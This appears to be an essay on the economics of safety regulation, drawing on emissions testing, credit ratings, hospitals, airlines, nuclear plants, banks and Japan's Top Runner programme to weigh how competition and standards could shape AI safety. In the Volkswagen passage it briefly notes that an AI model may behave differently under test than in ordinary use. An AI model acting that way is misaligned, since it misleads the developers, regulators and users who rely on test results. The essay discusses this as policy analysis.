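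None of this information would have existed without the law. Before Congress limited total emissions, a power plant could emit a ton of sulphur dioxide without buying an allowance, so there was no price to observe. A limit on the total harm from AI developers would be much harder to write, because nobody has a unit of harm that is as easy to measure and trade as a ton of gas.

### Official forecasts and actual costs

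The sulphur dioxide programme is one of many cases in which a regulation cost less than officials had forecast. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later studies for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules, counting a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the actual cost. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

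Harrington and colleagues also looked at the cost per unit, such as the cost per factory or per ton of pollution removed. For ordinary EPA and workplace safety rules, that forecast was often accurate, and when it was wrong it was too low about as often as too high, so the study doesn't show that firms usually find cheaper methods once they have to comply. Officials had mostly misjudged how much the rules would do. If they expect 1,000 factories to spend $100,000 each and only 600 do, because the others have already cleaned up or don't comply, the total is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the forecast for each factory was right. The rule also removes less pollution than expected, so its benefits are smaller too.

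For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, however, forecasts of unit costs were consistently too high, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. This fits the argument that competition uncovers cheaper methods when firms are free to choose how to comply. But the sample included only a few such rules, and officials may have chosen incentives for problems that already had several possible solutions.

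Later reviews have made the pattern less clear. *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (Office of Management and Budget, 2005) examined 47 rules and found that agencies tended to overestimate costs but overestimated benefits even more. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (Harrington, 2006) extended the comparison to 61 rules and found no clear bias in the estimated ratio of benefits to costs. In 2014, the EPA published case studies of five of its own rules. Several suggested that it had overestimated costs, but the agency did not find the evidence conclusive.

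Agencies rarely check what a rule actually cost, and the few dozen rules that have been reviewed may not be typical of the thousands that haven't. Once every firm has complied, it is also hard to tell what they would have spent without the rule. A legislator who hears that an AI safety rule will be ruinous has some reason to doubt it, but the record does not support automatically halving the cost estimate.

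### What dangerous jobs pay

Exhaust limits and permits show what protection costs to supply, while wages can show what it is worth to the person at risk. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that employers have to pay more for disagreeable work. Economists use the extra pay for dangerous jobs to estimate how much money people will accept for a small increase in their chance of death.

Suppose that two jobs are alike except that one kills 1 more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,370 a year more. Ten thousand workers in the dangerous job together receive an extra $13.7 million, and on average one more of them dies:

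value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,370 ÷ 0.0001 = $13.7 million.

That sum adds up what many people each accept for a small risk, and nobody in the example would sell their life for it. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024 and adjusts its figure as prices and incomes rise. The EPA's standard figure, which comes from 26 studies, mostly about wages, is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million at 2024 prices before any adjustment for income.

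The same pay gap is also evidence about the employer's costs. If the employer could remove the extra danger for $1,000 per worker each year, it would save $370 per worker by doing so, because it could then pay the ordinary wage. An employer that keeps paying the extra $1,370 has probably found that removing the danger would cost more than that, or has never checked.

Several things can distort the result. Workers can't demand extra pay for a danger they don't know about, such as a dust that causes cancer thirty years later. Dangerous jobs are often dirty and noisy, so part of the extra pay may be for the dirt and noise. People who could earn a lot anywhere tend to choose safe jobs, which makes danger look worse paid than it is. The people who take dangerous jobs may also mind the risk less than most. A worker with only one possible employer may have to accept the danger without extra pay.

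Researchers and journals also bias the estimates by favoring results that show a clear positive value. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life Exaggerated?*, found that correcting for this reduced the average from wage studies by 70 to 80%. Viscusi (2015) found much less bias in studies that used the official American count of workplace deaths, which is more accurate than the older data. Official values rely increasingly on those better studies, but an error as large as the one found in 2012 would matter a great deal. When Chan and colleagues lowered the value of a life from $6 million to $2 million, their estimate of the extra health damage from permit trading fell from $2.1 billion to about $750 million.

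Dangerous jobs can pay more even without a safety rule. To measure the extra pay for risk, economists need a reliable count of deaths in each kind of job, which governments have mostly collected. No such count exists for AI, and most of the people at risk do not work for the developer.

### What car buyers paid for airbags

Researchers can estimate how much people value safety from car prices, as they do from wages, by comparing models with different occupant death rates. Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990) estimated from American new-car prices that buyers valued a statistical life at about $3.4 million in 1986 dollars, or nearly $10 million at 2024 prices. The main difficulty is that safer cars are often also larger and more comfortable, and may attract careful drivers.

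Early sales can be a misleading guide to whether customers will pay for a safety feature. General Motors offered airbags as an option on some of its cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. Hardly anyone had seen an airbag work, and buyers had little way of judging what one was worth.

In 1984 the federal government required carmakers to phase in protection that worked without any action by the occupant, starting with 1987 models. Carmakers could use either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. Many chose the belts at first because they were cheaper, but Chrysler and others soon made driver's airbags standard, and thousands of people survived crashes in which an airbag inflated.

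Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, used data on American households' car choices to estimate what buyers would pay for airbags. They found that willingness to pay had risen considerably as people learned from experience how well airbags worked, and that carmakers were responding to this demand. On that view, airbags sold poorly in the 1970s less because buyers were indifferent than because they did not yet know how well airbags worked.

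The 1984 rule made this evidence possible by putting enough airbags on the road for buyers to learn about them, and by letting carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, so that cars with one competed against cars with the other. Congress then required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. Buyers could no longer choose a new car without one, so their purchases no longer showed what they thought an airbag was worth.

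## Industries in which competition raised or lowered safety

Besides revealing costs, competition can make an industry safer or more dangerous. In Chile, competition between inspection firms has made the air dirtier. In England, competition between hospitals seems to have increased deaths in the 1990s and reduced them after 2006. Much of the difference depends on whether customers can see how safe a product is, who gets hurt when it fails, and how often it fails.

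### Garages that test their customers' cars

Many American states leave emissions tests to private garages. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. A garage that fails a car also risks losing repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. In New York, drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage. On average, 7% of cars failed, so with each extra rival about 1 in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead.

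Several details suggest that the higher pass rates came from cheating rather than cleaner cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before the test, and the rules made this easier with cars from before the 2001 model year. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of those cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby. New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did.

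Bennett and colleagues calculate that there would have been at least 39,000 more failed tests over the four years if no garage had had a rival nearby. They estimate that the extra pollution was equivalent to adding a million cars to the road, assuming that each wrongly passed car might emit 20 times as much as an average one. That multiple is right for the dirtiest 1% of cars, but the dirtiest 5% emit about ten times the average. Using the lower multiple would bring the total below 400,000 cars.

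A more serious objection is that garages choose where to open, so neighbourhoods with many garages may differ from others in ways not recorded in the data. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively show cause and effect.

Chile offers a better test, because its government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars and firms before and after the government let in a new competitor. The government set out to do this in 13 markets. A new competitor raised a car's chance of passing at an existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the inspection rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected about half as many polluting cars.

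Air pollution in those markets rose by about 20%, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on traffic accidents. One possible reason is that drivers who learn their brakes are bad have them repaired even if the car passes inspection, since they would be in the crash themselves. They have no such reason to repair a dirty exhaust.

The government mostly added competitors where the number of cars was growing, so some of the extra pollution may have come from extra traffic. This matters less for the pass rates, because they come from following the same cars over time.

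The Chilean results also help explain why the effect in New York was so small. Most of the cheating began when a monopoly got its first competitor, and later competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already competed, they found virtually no effect, although other evidence showed that firms there were cheating. The New York estimate therefore measures the effect of adding one more garage where drivers can already choose lenient ones, which makes it a poor guide to the overall effect of competition.

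By a rough calculation, competition between inspection firms makes vehicle emissions in Santiago 31.3% higher than they would be if a single firm inspected all the cars. Abolishing the tests would make emissions 55.5% higher than under a single firm, so competition loses more than half of the reduction that testing could achieve. Competition also shortened inspections by 26%, but that could mean either better service or less careful work.

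Competition can make car inspections more lenient even when inspection firms don't do repairs. Sweden forbids these firms to do any other business and lets them set their own prices. After the country ended its state monopoly on inspections in 2010, stations with more competitors passed more cars. Barahona and colleagues suggest giving each area to one firm, or assigning each driver to a particular station, so that drivers can't shop around for an easy pass.

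### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. The company usually pays for the rating, and a higher one lets it borrow more cheaply. If the rating is too generous, investors who relied on it bear the loss.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. A third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could compare what Moody's and S&P did where Fitch was strong and where it was weak.

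An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share raised the average company's rating by 0.19 of a step, as if one company in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself at other times, the figure was about one in nine. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one of their calculations, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

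Becker and Milbourn favor an explanation based on reputation. A bond may default ten years after its first rating, so investors are slow to discover that an agency rated it too highly. Like the careful sellers in Shapiro's model, an agency stays strict only if its future business is profitable enough to be worth protecting, and competition makes that business less profitable.

However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn checked whether companies in those industries had become harder to judge, and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well there as elsewhere. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. The effect of competition on company ratings is therefore much less certain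 than its effect on car inspections.

The evidence on government credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so established agencies do not always copy a lenient newcomer.

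Becker and Milbourn mention two cases in which competition improved financial judgments. In one, S&P began rating insurance companies, which a single agency had rated before. The other is the market for forecasts of companies' results. The investors who use these forecasts indirectly pay the analysts who make them, and everyone soon finds out whether a forecast was right.

Having the investor pay for a rating does not help if the investor also wants a generous one. American life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, so high ratings save them money. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) examines private ratings, which only the paying investor sees. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds of the same grade, a difference equivalent to about three rating steps. Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings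 Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that research by Li, Oh and Ricciardi also found private ratings more inflated and less accurate. Drexler and Polacek attribute the growth of private ratings to a change in the capital rules, so their results are evidence about what happens when customers want leniency, not about how many agencies there should be.

### Hospitals in England and the United States

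Unlike drivers at an emissions test, patients suffer when the work is careless. Competition should therefore make hospitals safer if patients, or the people who choose for them, can tell which hospitals are good.

In 1991 the British government made English hospitals compete for contracts with local health authorities and some family doctors. Hospitals could negotiate prices, but nobody published their death rates until 1999. *Competition and Quality* (Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage, 2008) compared areas where hospitals had many or few potential competitors, while the government encouraged competition and after it stopped. It found that competition raised the death rate among heart attack patients and shortened waiting lists. Buyers could see waiting times but not death rates, so hospitals apparently put shorter waits ahead of preventing deaths. One weakness is that the study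 judges a whole hospital's safety mainly by one emergency condition.

The government tried again in 2006. This time it fixed the price of each treatment in advance, and patients could use more information about quality to choose a hospital. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) compared hospitals before and after the change, in areas where patients had a real choice and areas where they had little. Where the market was 10% less concentrated, deaths after heart attacks fell by about 3%, and costs did not rise.

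A simple formula shows why the result might have reversed. Let *m* be what a hospital earns on one more patient, as a share of the price, after paying for that patient's treatment. Let *e* be the percentage by which its number of patients grows when it spends 1% more on quality. A hospital that wants the largest surplus will then choose

spending on quality ÷ revenue = *m* × *e*.

Competition on price lowers *m*. Competition raises *e*, but only if somebody can see the quality. With invented numbers:

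| | *m* | *e* | Share of revenue spent on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little competition | 20% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Competition on price, with quality hidden | 10% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Competition at a fixed price, with quality visible | 20% | 0.4 | 8% |

English hospitals are public bodies and don't simply maximise a surplus, but they needed the income that patients brought.

Critics of this research, and of a similar study by Zack Cooper and colleagues, point out that heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital because an ambulance takes them there, and that better heart attack treatments were spreading at the time. Defenders reply that heart attack deaths are a sign of how well the whole hospital is run. Gaynor, Propper and Stephan Seiler (2016) partly answered the first objection by studying heart bypass patients, who do choose their hospital, and found that they became more likely to pick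 hospitals with low death rates after the reform.

Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani (2021) studied planned operations and found that hospitals with more rivals got worse at hip and knee replacements after 2006, but did not change at heart bypasses. The researchers think the fixed price was probably too low to cover the cost of hip and knee replacements. If so, *m* in the formula is negative for these operations, and a hospital has no financial reason to attract patients by treating them well. A fixed price therefore protects quality only if it is high enough to cover the cost of treatment.

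American evidence fits the same pattern. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart attack patients between 1985 and 1994. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, paid for their care at prices it set. Because a very good hospital may attract everybody and look like a monopoly, they measured competition by where patients would probably have gone if only distance and similar factors mattered. In 1991, patients in the least competitive quarter of markets were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter.

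Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town (2003) found the opposite for Medicare patients in Southern California. Death rates were higher where hospitals competed for them, and lower where hospitals competed for patients with private managed-care plans. Low Medicare payments would explain this, just as low payments would explain the English results for hips and knees.

### Airlines after deregulation

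In 1978 Congress began to let American airlines choose their own fares and routes. The government kept its safety rules and inspectors, and the accident rate kept falling as it had for decades, although many people had feared that price wars would lead airlines to skimp on maintenance. Cheaper tickets also drew some travellers away from driving, which is more dangerous.

Better aircraft, engines and air traffic control were making flying safer anyway, so the trend does not prove that competition was harmless. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose compared 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to come before higher accident rates, particularly at the smaller carriers. Competition may therefore have made some financially weak airlines slightly more dangerous, even while the industry as a whole became safer.

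Profits can fall for many reasons besides competition, such as expensive fuel, and accidents are so rare that a few crashes can change the estimate. In *Perils and Profits*, Peter Madsen (2013) found that in later American data, accidents and lesser incidents were most common at airlines whose profits were close to their target, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it.

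Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but they hear about crashes. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that an airline's shares fell after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. However, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) put the average fall in an airline's market value after a serious accident at only about 1%. Insurance, investigators and maintenance rules probably did more than passengers to keep airlines careful.

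### Nuclear plants after their sale

From the late 1990s, regulated American electricity companies transferred about half of the country's reactors to firms that sold power at market prices. Some politicians worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors, before and after the transfer, with those that stayed under price regulation. Its measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse on any measure and improved on some.

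The cost of a shutdown helps explain why. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour costs its owner $1.2 million in sales each day it is out of service. A regulated company could often charge its customers for replacement power, but the new owners bore the loss themselves. Many faults that can lead to an accident, such as a failing pump, also stop a reactor from running. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' output by about 10%, mostly through fewer and shorter shutdowns.

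This incentive fails when a precaution itself requires a shutdown. In late 2001 the American nuclear regulator wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner persuaded the regulator to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The plant stayed shut for two years, so the delay was a bad risk even for the owner.

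Hausman could not measure the chance of a meltdown because none happened at the plants she studied, and small incidents are an imperfect guide to that chance. Every plant also had government inspectors, so the results show that competition can be compatible with safety under close supervision, but they provide little evidence about what would happen without that supervision.

### Banks with little to lose

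Banks are the clearest example of how competition can encourage a firm to gamble. Suppose a bank expects future profits worth 50 today and can take a bet with an even chance of gaining 30 or going bankrupt. The possible gain is worth 15 on average and the possible bankruptcy costs the bank 25 on average, so it declines. If competition reduces its future profits to 20, the average loss from bankruptcy falls to 10 and the bank takes the bet. Depositors don't object, because the government insures their money. If the bankruptcy would cost the insurer 100, the bet is bad for society in both cases.

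Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) linked market power to safety among US banks as states and the federal government relaxed limits on competition. Banks whose market value was high compared with their assets, which he took as a sign of market power, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which indicated that those depositors considered them safer. But a well-managed bank may be both valuable and safe without having any market power.

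John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) showed that competition could also make a bank's loans safer by lowering the interest it charges. Borrowers who must pay high interest may take bigger risks or fail more often.

Later studies disagree about whether competition makes banks safer. Martin Goetz (2018) found that American banks became more stable when states opened their markets to outside banks, while Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin (2017) studied the same kind of reform and found that competition made banks riskier. Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found an average effect close to zero. These studies measured competition and stability in different ways, so the average may combine harmful effects in some markets with helpful ones in others.

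### Which industries resemble AI development

The table compares these industries with two kinds of AI safety. One is reliability, which means that a model does the customer's work properly. The other is protection of outsiders, which includes misuse filters and security for model weights.

| Industry | Can customers judge safety? | Who bears most of the harm? | How often do failures happen? | Effect of competition on safety |
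|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions tests | They can, but want a pass | People who breathe the air | Often, but hard to trace | Lowered it |
| Company credit ratings | Only after years | Investors | Rarely, and late | Perhaps lowered it |
| English hospitals, 1990s | No | Patients | Often enough to count | Lowered it |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Patients | Often enough to count | Raised it for heart attacks, lowered it for hips and knees |
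| American airlines | Mostly through news of crashes | Passengers and crew | Rarely | No clear harm overall |
| American nuclear plants | No, but inspectors can | Neighbours, and the owner if the plant shuts | Small faults often, disasters almost never | No decline, some improvement |
| Banks | Insured depositors have no reason to | The deposit insurer and the wider economy | In occasional waves | Disputed |
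| AI: reliability | Partly | Customers | Often | Not measured |
| AI: protection of outsiders | Hardly | Other people | Serious failures rarely | Not measured |

Competition over the reliability of AI models most resembles competition among English hospitals after 2006, when the government fixed hospital prices. Customers are themselves harmed by a model's failures and see enough of them to compare models. Competition should therefore improve reliability, much as restaurant grades gave owners in Los Angeles a reason to care about hygiene. But no government fixes the price of an AI model. A price war would shrink the profit margin, *m*, and give developers less reason to spend money even on quality that customers can see.

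Vehicle inspection is the closest match for AI safety measures that protect outsiders. The customer wants the task done, and someone else suffers if the developer is too lenient. Newcomers may also be more lenient than established firms, as they were in New York. But the pressure on an AI developer to be lenient is probably weaker. New York garages failed 7% of cars, while Anthropic's 2026 misuse filter flagged about 0.05% of traffic, so most customers hardly notice it. Developers can also compete on price and ability, whereas a garage with a fixed price could compete on little except speed and an easy pass. The comparison fits much better for biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work sets off the filters.

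The closest parallel in AI is with firms that test models on behalf of developers. A developer that chose and paid its own tester would be in the position of a driver choosing a garage to inspect their car, or a company paying for its own credit rating. A tester might risk more by being strict than a garage does, because there are only a few large developers and losing one could mean losing much of its income. Chile's experience suggests that even a second tester could be enough to lead to lenient testing if developers were free to choose between them.

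Banks and nuclear plants are more useful comparisons for catastrophic risks. Like Keeley's banks, a developer with large expected profits has a reason to avoid any gamble that could destroy the company, while one that is falling behind has much less to lose. Governments don't insure AI developers' debts as they do bank deposits, but a developer that can't pay for a disaster also leaves others to bear most of the loss.

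An AI developer can also lose money if carelessness leads to a shutdown. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave every developer a commercial reason to fix weak safeguards before a launch. But a reactor earns nothing while it is shut, whereas a developer that only pauses training can keep selling its existing models. Reactors also change little over decades, and government inspectors work at each plant. AI developers replace their models every few months, so inspectors would have much less time to learn what usually goes wrong.

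A plane crash is impossible to miss, and investigators usually find the cause. Harm from an AI model, however, may look like an ordinary fraud or computer attack, and people may not connect it with the developer. If they don't, the developer won't lose customers or market value.

Relying on tests instead has risks, as the car industry shows. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with devices that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fierce competition among carmakers to more cheating. An AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody designed it to, so a developer could pass on misleading results in good faith. Independent researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. They can't easily check AI models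 this way, because most records of how a model behaves in ordinary use belong to the developer and its customers.

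## How regulators turn competitors' results into standards

When one company shows that it can afford a safety measure, a regulator may want to require that measure of every company. But one success doesn't show whether or how soon the others can match it. Honda's engine met the 1975 exhaust limits years before the whole industry could. Economists and governments have designed several ways to learn from the best firms without assuming that all firms are alike.

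### Setting each firm's price by its rivals' costs

A local water company has no competitors, so a regulator usually sets its price. If the price covers whatever the company spends, the company gains nothing by spending less. If the regulator sets a lower price, it has to guess how low the company's costs could be.

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed making the price depend on the costs of similar firms elsewhere. In the simplest version, each firm's price is the average cost of the others. Suppose that three water companies serve separate regions at costs of 8, 10 and 12 per unit:

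| Company | Own cost | Price | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 9 | −3 |

B's own cost has no effect on B's price. If B cuts its cost to 9, it still charges 10 and earns 1 per unit. A's price falls to 10.50 and C's to 8.50, which puts more pressure on them to cut their own costs. Every company has reason to keep cutting costs until a further cut would cost more than it saves. If the companies are alike, they all end up at the same low cost, and customers pay a price equal to that cost. The regulator only needs to see the companies' accounts and doesn't have to know the cheapest method.

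*Yardstick Competition*, a study from the Dutch research institute CPB, explains that this version was Shleifer's fallback. In his full scheme, the price covers only the cost of supplying one more unit, and a separate payment covers what firms typically spend to become more efficient.

No government sets the price of AI models, but a government could use the same rule to pay for safety work. If it wanted every developer to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, it could pay each developer the average of what the others had spent. A developer that found a cheaper way to run the tests would keep the difference, and the government would learn what the tests cost.

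### Collusion, geography and careless work

Yardstick competition fails if the firms collude. Suppose all three water companies could supply water at 8 but agree to keep their costs at 12. Each can then charge 12, and their managers don't have to economise. The companies could also spend 8, report 12 and keep the extra 4.

Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, tested how easily this happens. In one part of the experiment, 132 students played the managers of paired firms, one twice as large as the other, for at least 20 rounds. They could chat anonymously before choosing their costs. Managers gained from somewhat higher costs, which stood for an easier life, and did best together if both chose 12. The researchers compared four ways of setting the price:

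| What set a firm's price | Average price | Rounds with full collusion |
|---|---|---|
| The lower of the two costs | 11.65 | 92% |
| The average of the two costs | 10.99 | 71% |
| The average weighted by firm size | 10.76 | 43% |
| The other firm's cost | 9.80 | 56% |

Using the other firm's cost, as Shleifer suggested, gave the lowest average price, though the difference from the weighted-average rule was small enough to be due to chance. Without collusion the price should have been 1, so even under this rule it was much closer to the cartel price than to the competitive one. Real firms can't talk as freely as the students did, because agreements of this kind are illegal. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and an exemption from antitrust law would let them talk more.

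Basing the price on the lowest cost did worst, although it sounds like the toughest rule. The firm with the lowest cost then determines its own price, so if it cuts its cost by 1, its price also falls by 1 and it gains nothing. A regulator that bases its standard on the best firm's results can easily remove that firm's incentive to improve.

The yardstick is also unfair when firms face different circumstances. If C is as efficient as A but pumping water through its mountainous region adds 4 to its costs, C loses 3 on every unit. A regulator that can measure the extra 4 can leave it out of the comparison and add it back afterwards, which gives C a price of 13 and a profit of 1. The water regulator for England and Wales tried to correct for such differences in its 1999 review. According to *Yardstick Competition*, the regulator collected figures on some 50 types of cost and details such as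 how much of a company's water came from rivers. It gave the less efficient companies five years to catch up.

AI developers differ in ways that would be harder to correct for. A misuse filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a large model than to the cost of running a small one. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't make other people run the filter, so a regulator couldn't work out what the same protection would cost that developer by adjusting the average.

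Firms can also cut costs by doing worse work. *Yardstick Competition* recommends weaker rewards for saving money where safety matters and nobody can verify it. In the example of tests for biological weapons, the developer that tested most carelessly would keep the most government money. Its low cost would also reduce the payments to its rivals, giving them a reason to test carelessly too. A regulator should therefore compare costs only between measures it knows are about equally effective.

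### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's Top Runner programme, which dates from a 1998 law, turns the best result into a standard without regulating prices. Officials find the most energy-efficient product on sale in a category, such as refrigerators of a certain size, and normally make its efficiency the target for all manufacturers. They can disregard a product that depends on one company's patent or costs too much for the energy it saves.

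Kim (2025), in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*, reports that the programme now covers 32 products and gives manufacturers three to ten years to reach a target. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across all the units it sells, so it can still sell some less efficient models. The government can publicly name a company that falls short, order it to improve and fine it up to a million yen. The maximum fine is less than $10,000, so large manufacturers probably worry more about their reputations.

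ECCJ's *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), from Japan's energy conservation centre, and Kim compare the expected improvements in efficiency with the results:

| Product | Period | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

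Kim writes that every category did better than expected, but the last row contradicts this. Small air conditioners may have fallen short because officials expected the technology to improve and set the 2010 target 3 to 4% above the best product of 2005, according to IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC* (2017). A change in which models people bought could also explain the shortfall.

The refrigerator results are impressive but ambiguous. Manufacturers may have found better methods than officials expected, or the targets may have been too easy. Some of the improvement would have happened without a target. The figures don't show what manufacturers spent. The price of the best refrigerator at the time gives a rough idea of what efficiency cost its buyers, but a rival with different factories might have to spend much more to match that efficiency.

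APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* criticises the programme for encouraging small improvements rather than new inventions, and notes that the best product on sale can be a poor guide to what is feasible. If every manufacturer sells a mediocre product, the standard will be mediocre too. The same could happen if AI developers all use similar misuse filters.

A Top Runner standard for AI would need a measure as clear as electricity use. China already has a rough one for chatbots. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a technical standard that requires models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and at most 5% of those they should answer. The standard limits both the danger and the loss of usefulness, which is one part of the cost. None of the three Claude models tested for *BioFirewall* would have met those limits on its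 biological sequences. A Top Runner standard would start from the best results developers had achieved and give the others time to match them.

Two features of the Japanese programme would not suit AI. Averaging makes sense for refrigerators because the electricity one saves offsets the electricity another wastes, but a well-guarded AI model doesn't offset the harm done by one that helps somebody build a bomb. A target date three to ten years away would also be far too late for models that developers replace every few months.

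### The ratchet effect

Firms that expect a good result to become next year's requirement have a reason to hide it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers knew it well, because beating one year's target usually meant a higher one the next.

Suppose a regulator sets a firm's price each year at what the firm spent per unit the year before. The firm now spends 10 and could cut that to 8 by paying 3 once for better equipment. It would earn an extra 2 in the first year, but then the price would fall to 8 and the extra profit would disappear. The firm would lose 1 overall, so it doesn't buy the equipment, even though the equipment would save 2 a year for many years.

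Under yardstick competition, the same firm would keep charging 10 for as long as its rivals' costs stayed at 10, so it would recover the 3 within two years. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* shows that, in theory, comparing firms can remove the ratchet effect entirely if their hidden costs are related. Short-term contracts are enough for this unless there is a limit to what the regulator can make a firm pay, in which case the regulator needs long-term ones.

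The leading firm may want its result to become the standard. If a regulator bases an efficiency target on the most efficient refrigerator, the manufacturer of that refrigerator already meets the target, while its rivals have to redesign theirs. The leading firm has a reason to hide a result only if it would also find that result hard to repeat or improve on.

AI developers face both incentives. Their voluntary safety frameworks helped shape California's law, so a developer that makes a strict promise risks having it written into law and being unable to take it back. Anthropic could loosen its commitments in February 2026 because they were voluntary. A company that expects the law to copy its promises may make vaguer ones, or adopt a precaution without announcing it.

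On the other hand, Anthropic published the low cost of its misuse filter, even though doing so makes it easier for a government to require one. Anthropic supports some regulation and already runs the filter, so a requirement would cost it little, and its openness is weak evidence that a developer opposed to regulation would do the same. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI developers hold back because of the ratchet effect.

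Developers could withhold a great deal without anyone noticing. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that governments know little about advanced models beyond what companies have chosen to disclose. She proposes a national register in which developers would have to describe each advanced model's size, training data, safety tests and known risks. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that the model was registered, so an unregistered developer would lose customers.

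Only the government would see the entries. This would protect trade secrets from rivals but would not remove the ratchet effect, because the same government could tighten the rules. The proposed entries don't include what safety measures cost, so a regulator that wanted to compare costs would have to ask for them separately. It could encourage honest answers by promising not to tighten a standard for a fixed period. With AI, a promise long enough to reassure developers might leave the standard badly out of date.

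### Private regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that regulators compete too. They first published the idea in 2019. In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every AI developer must hire one of them, and can switch to another. These regulators set detailed rules, check that developers follow them and can impose fines if the government authorises it.

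Hadfield and Clark use red-teaming for biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every developer of advanced models had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests gave high confidence that terrorists could not get significant help from a model. The testing companies could choose their own methods. One might employ biologists to question the model, and another might train a second AI to attack it.

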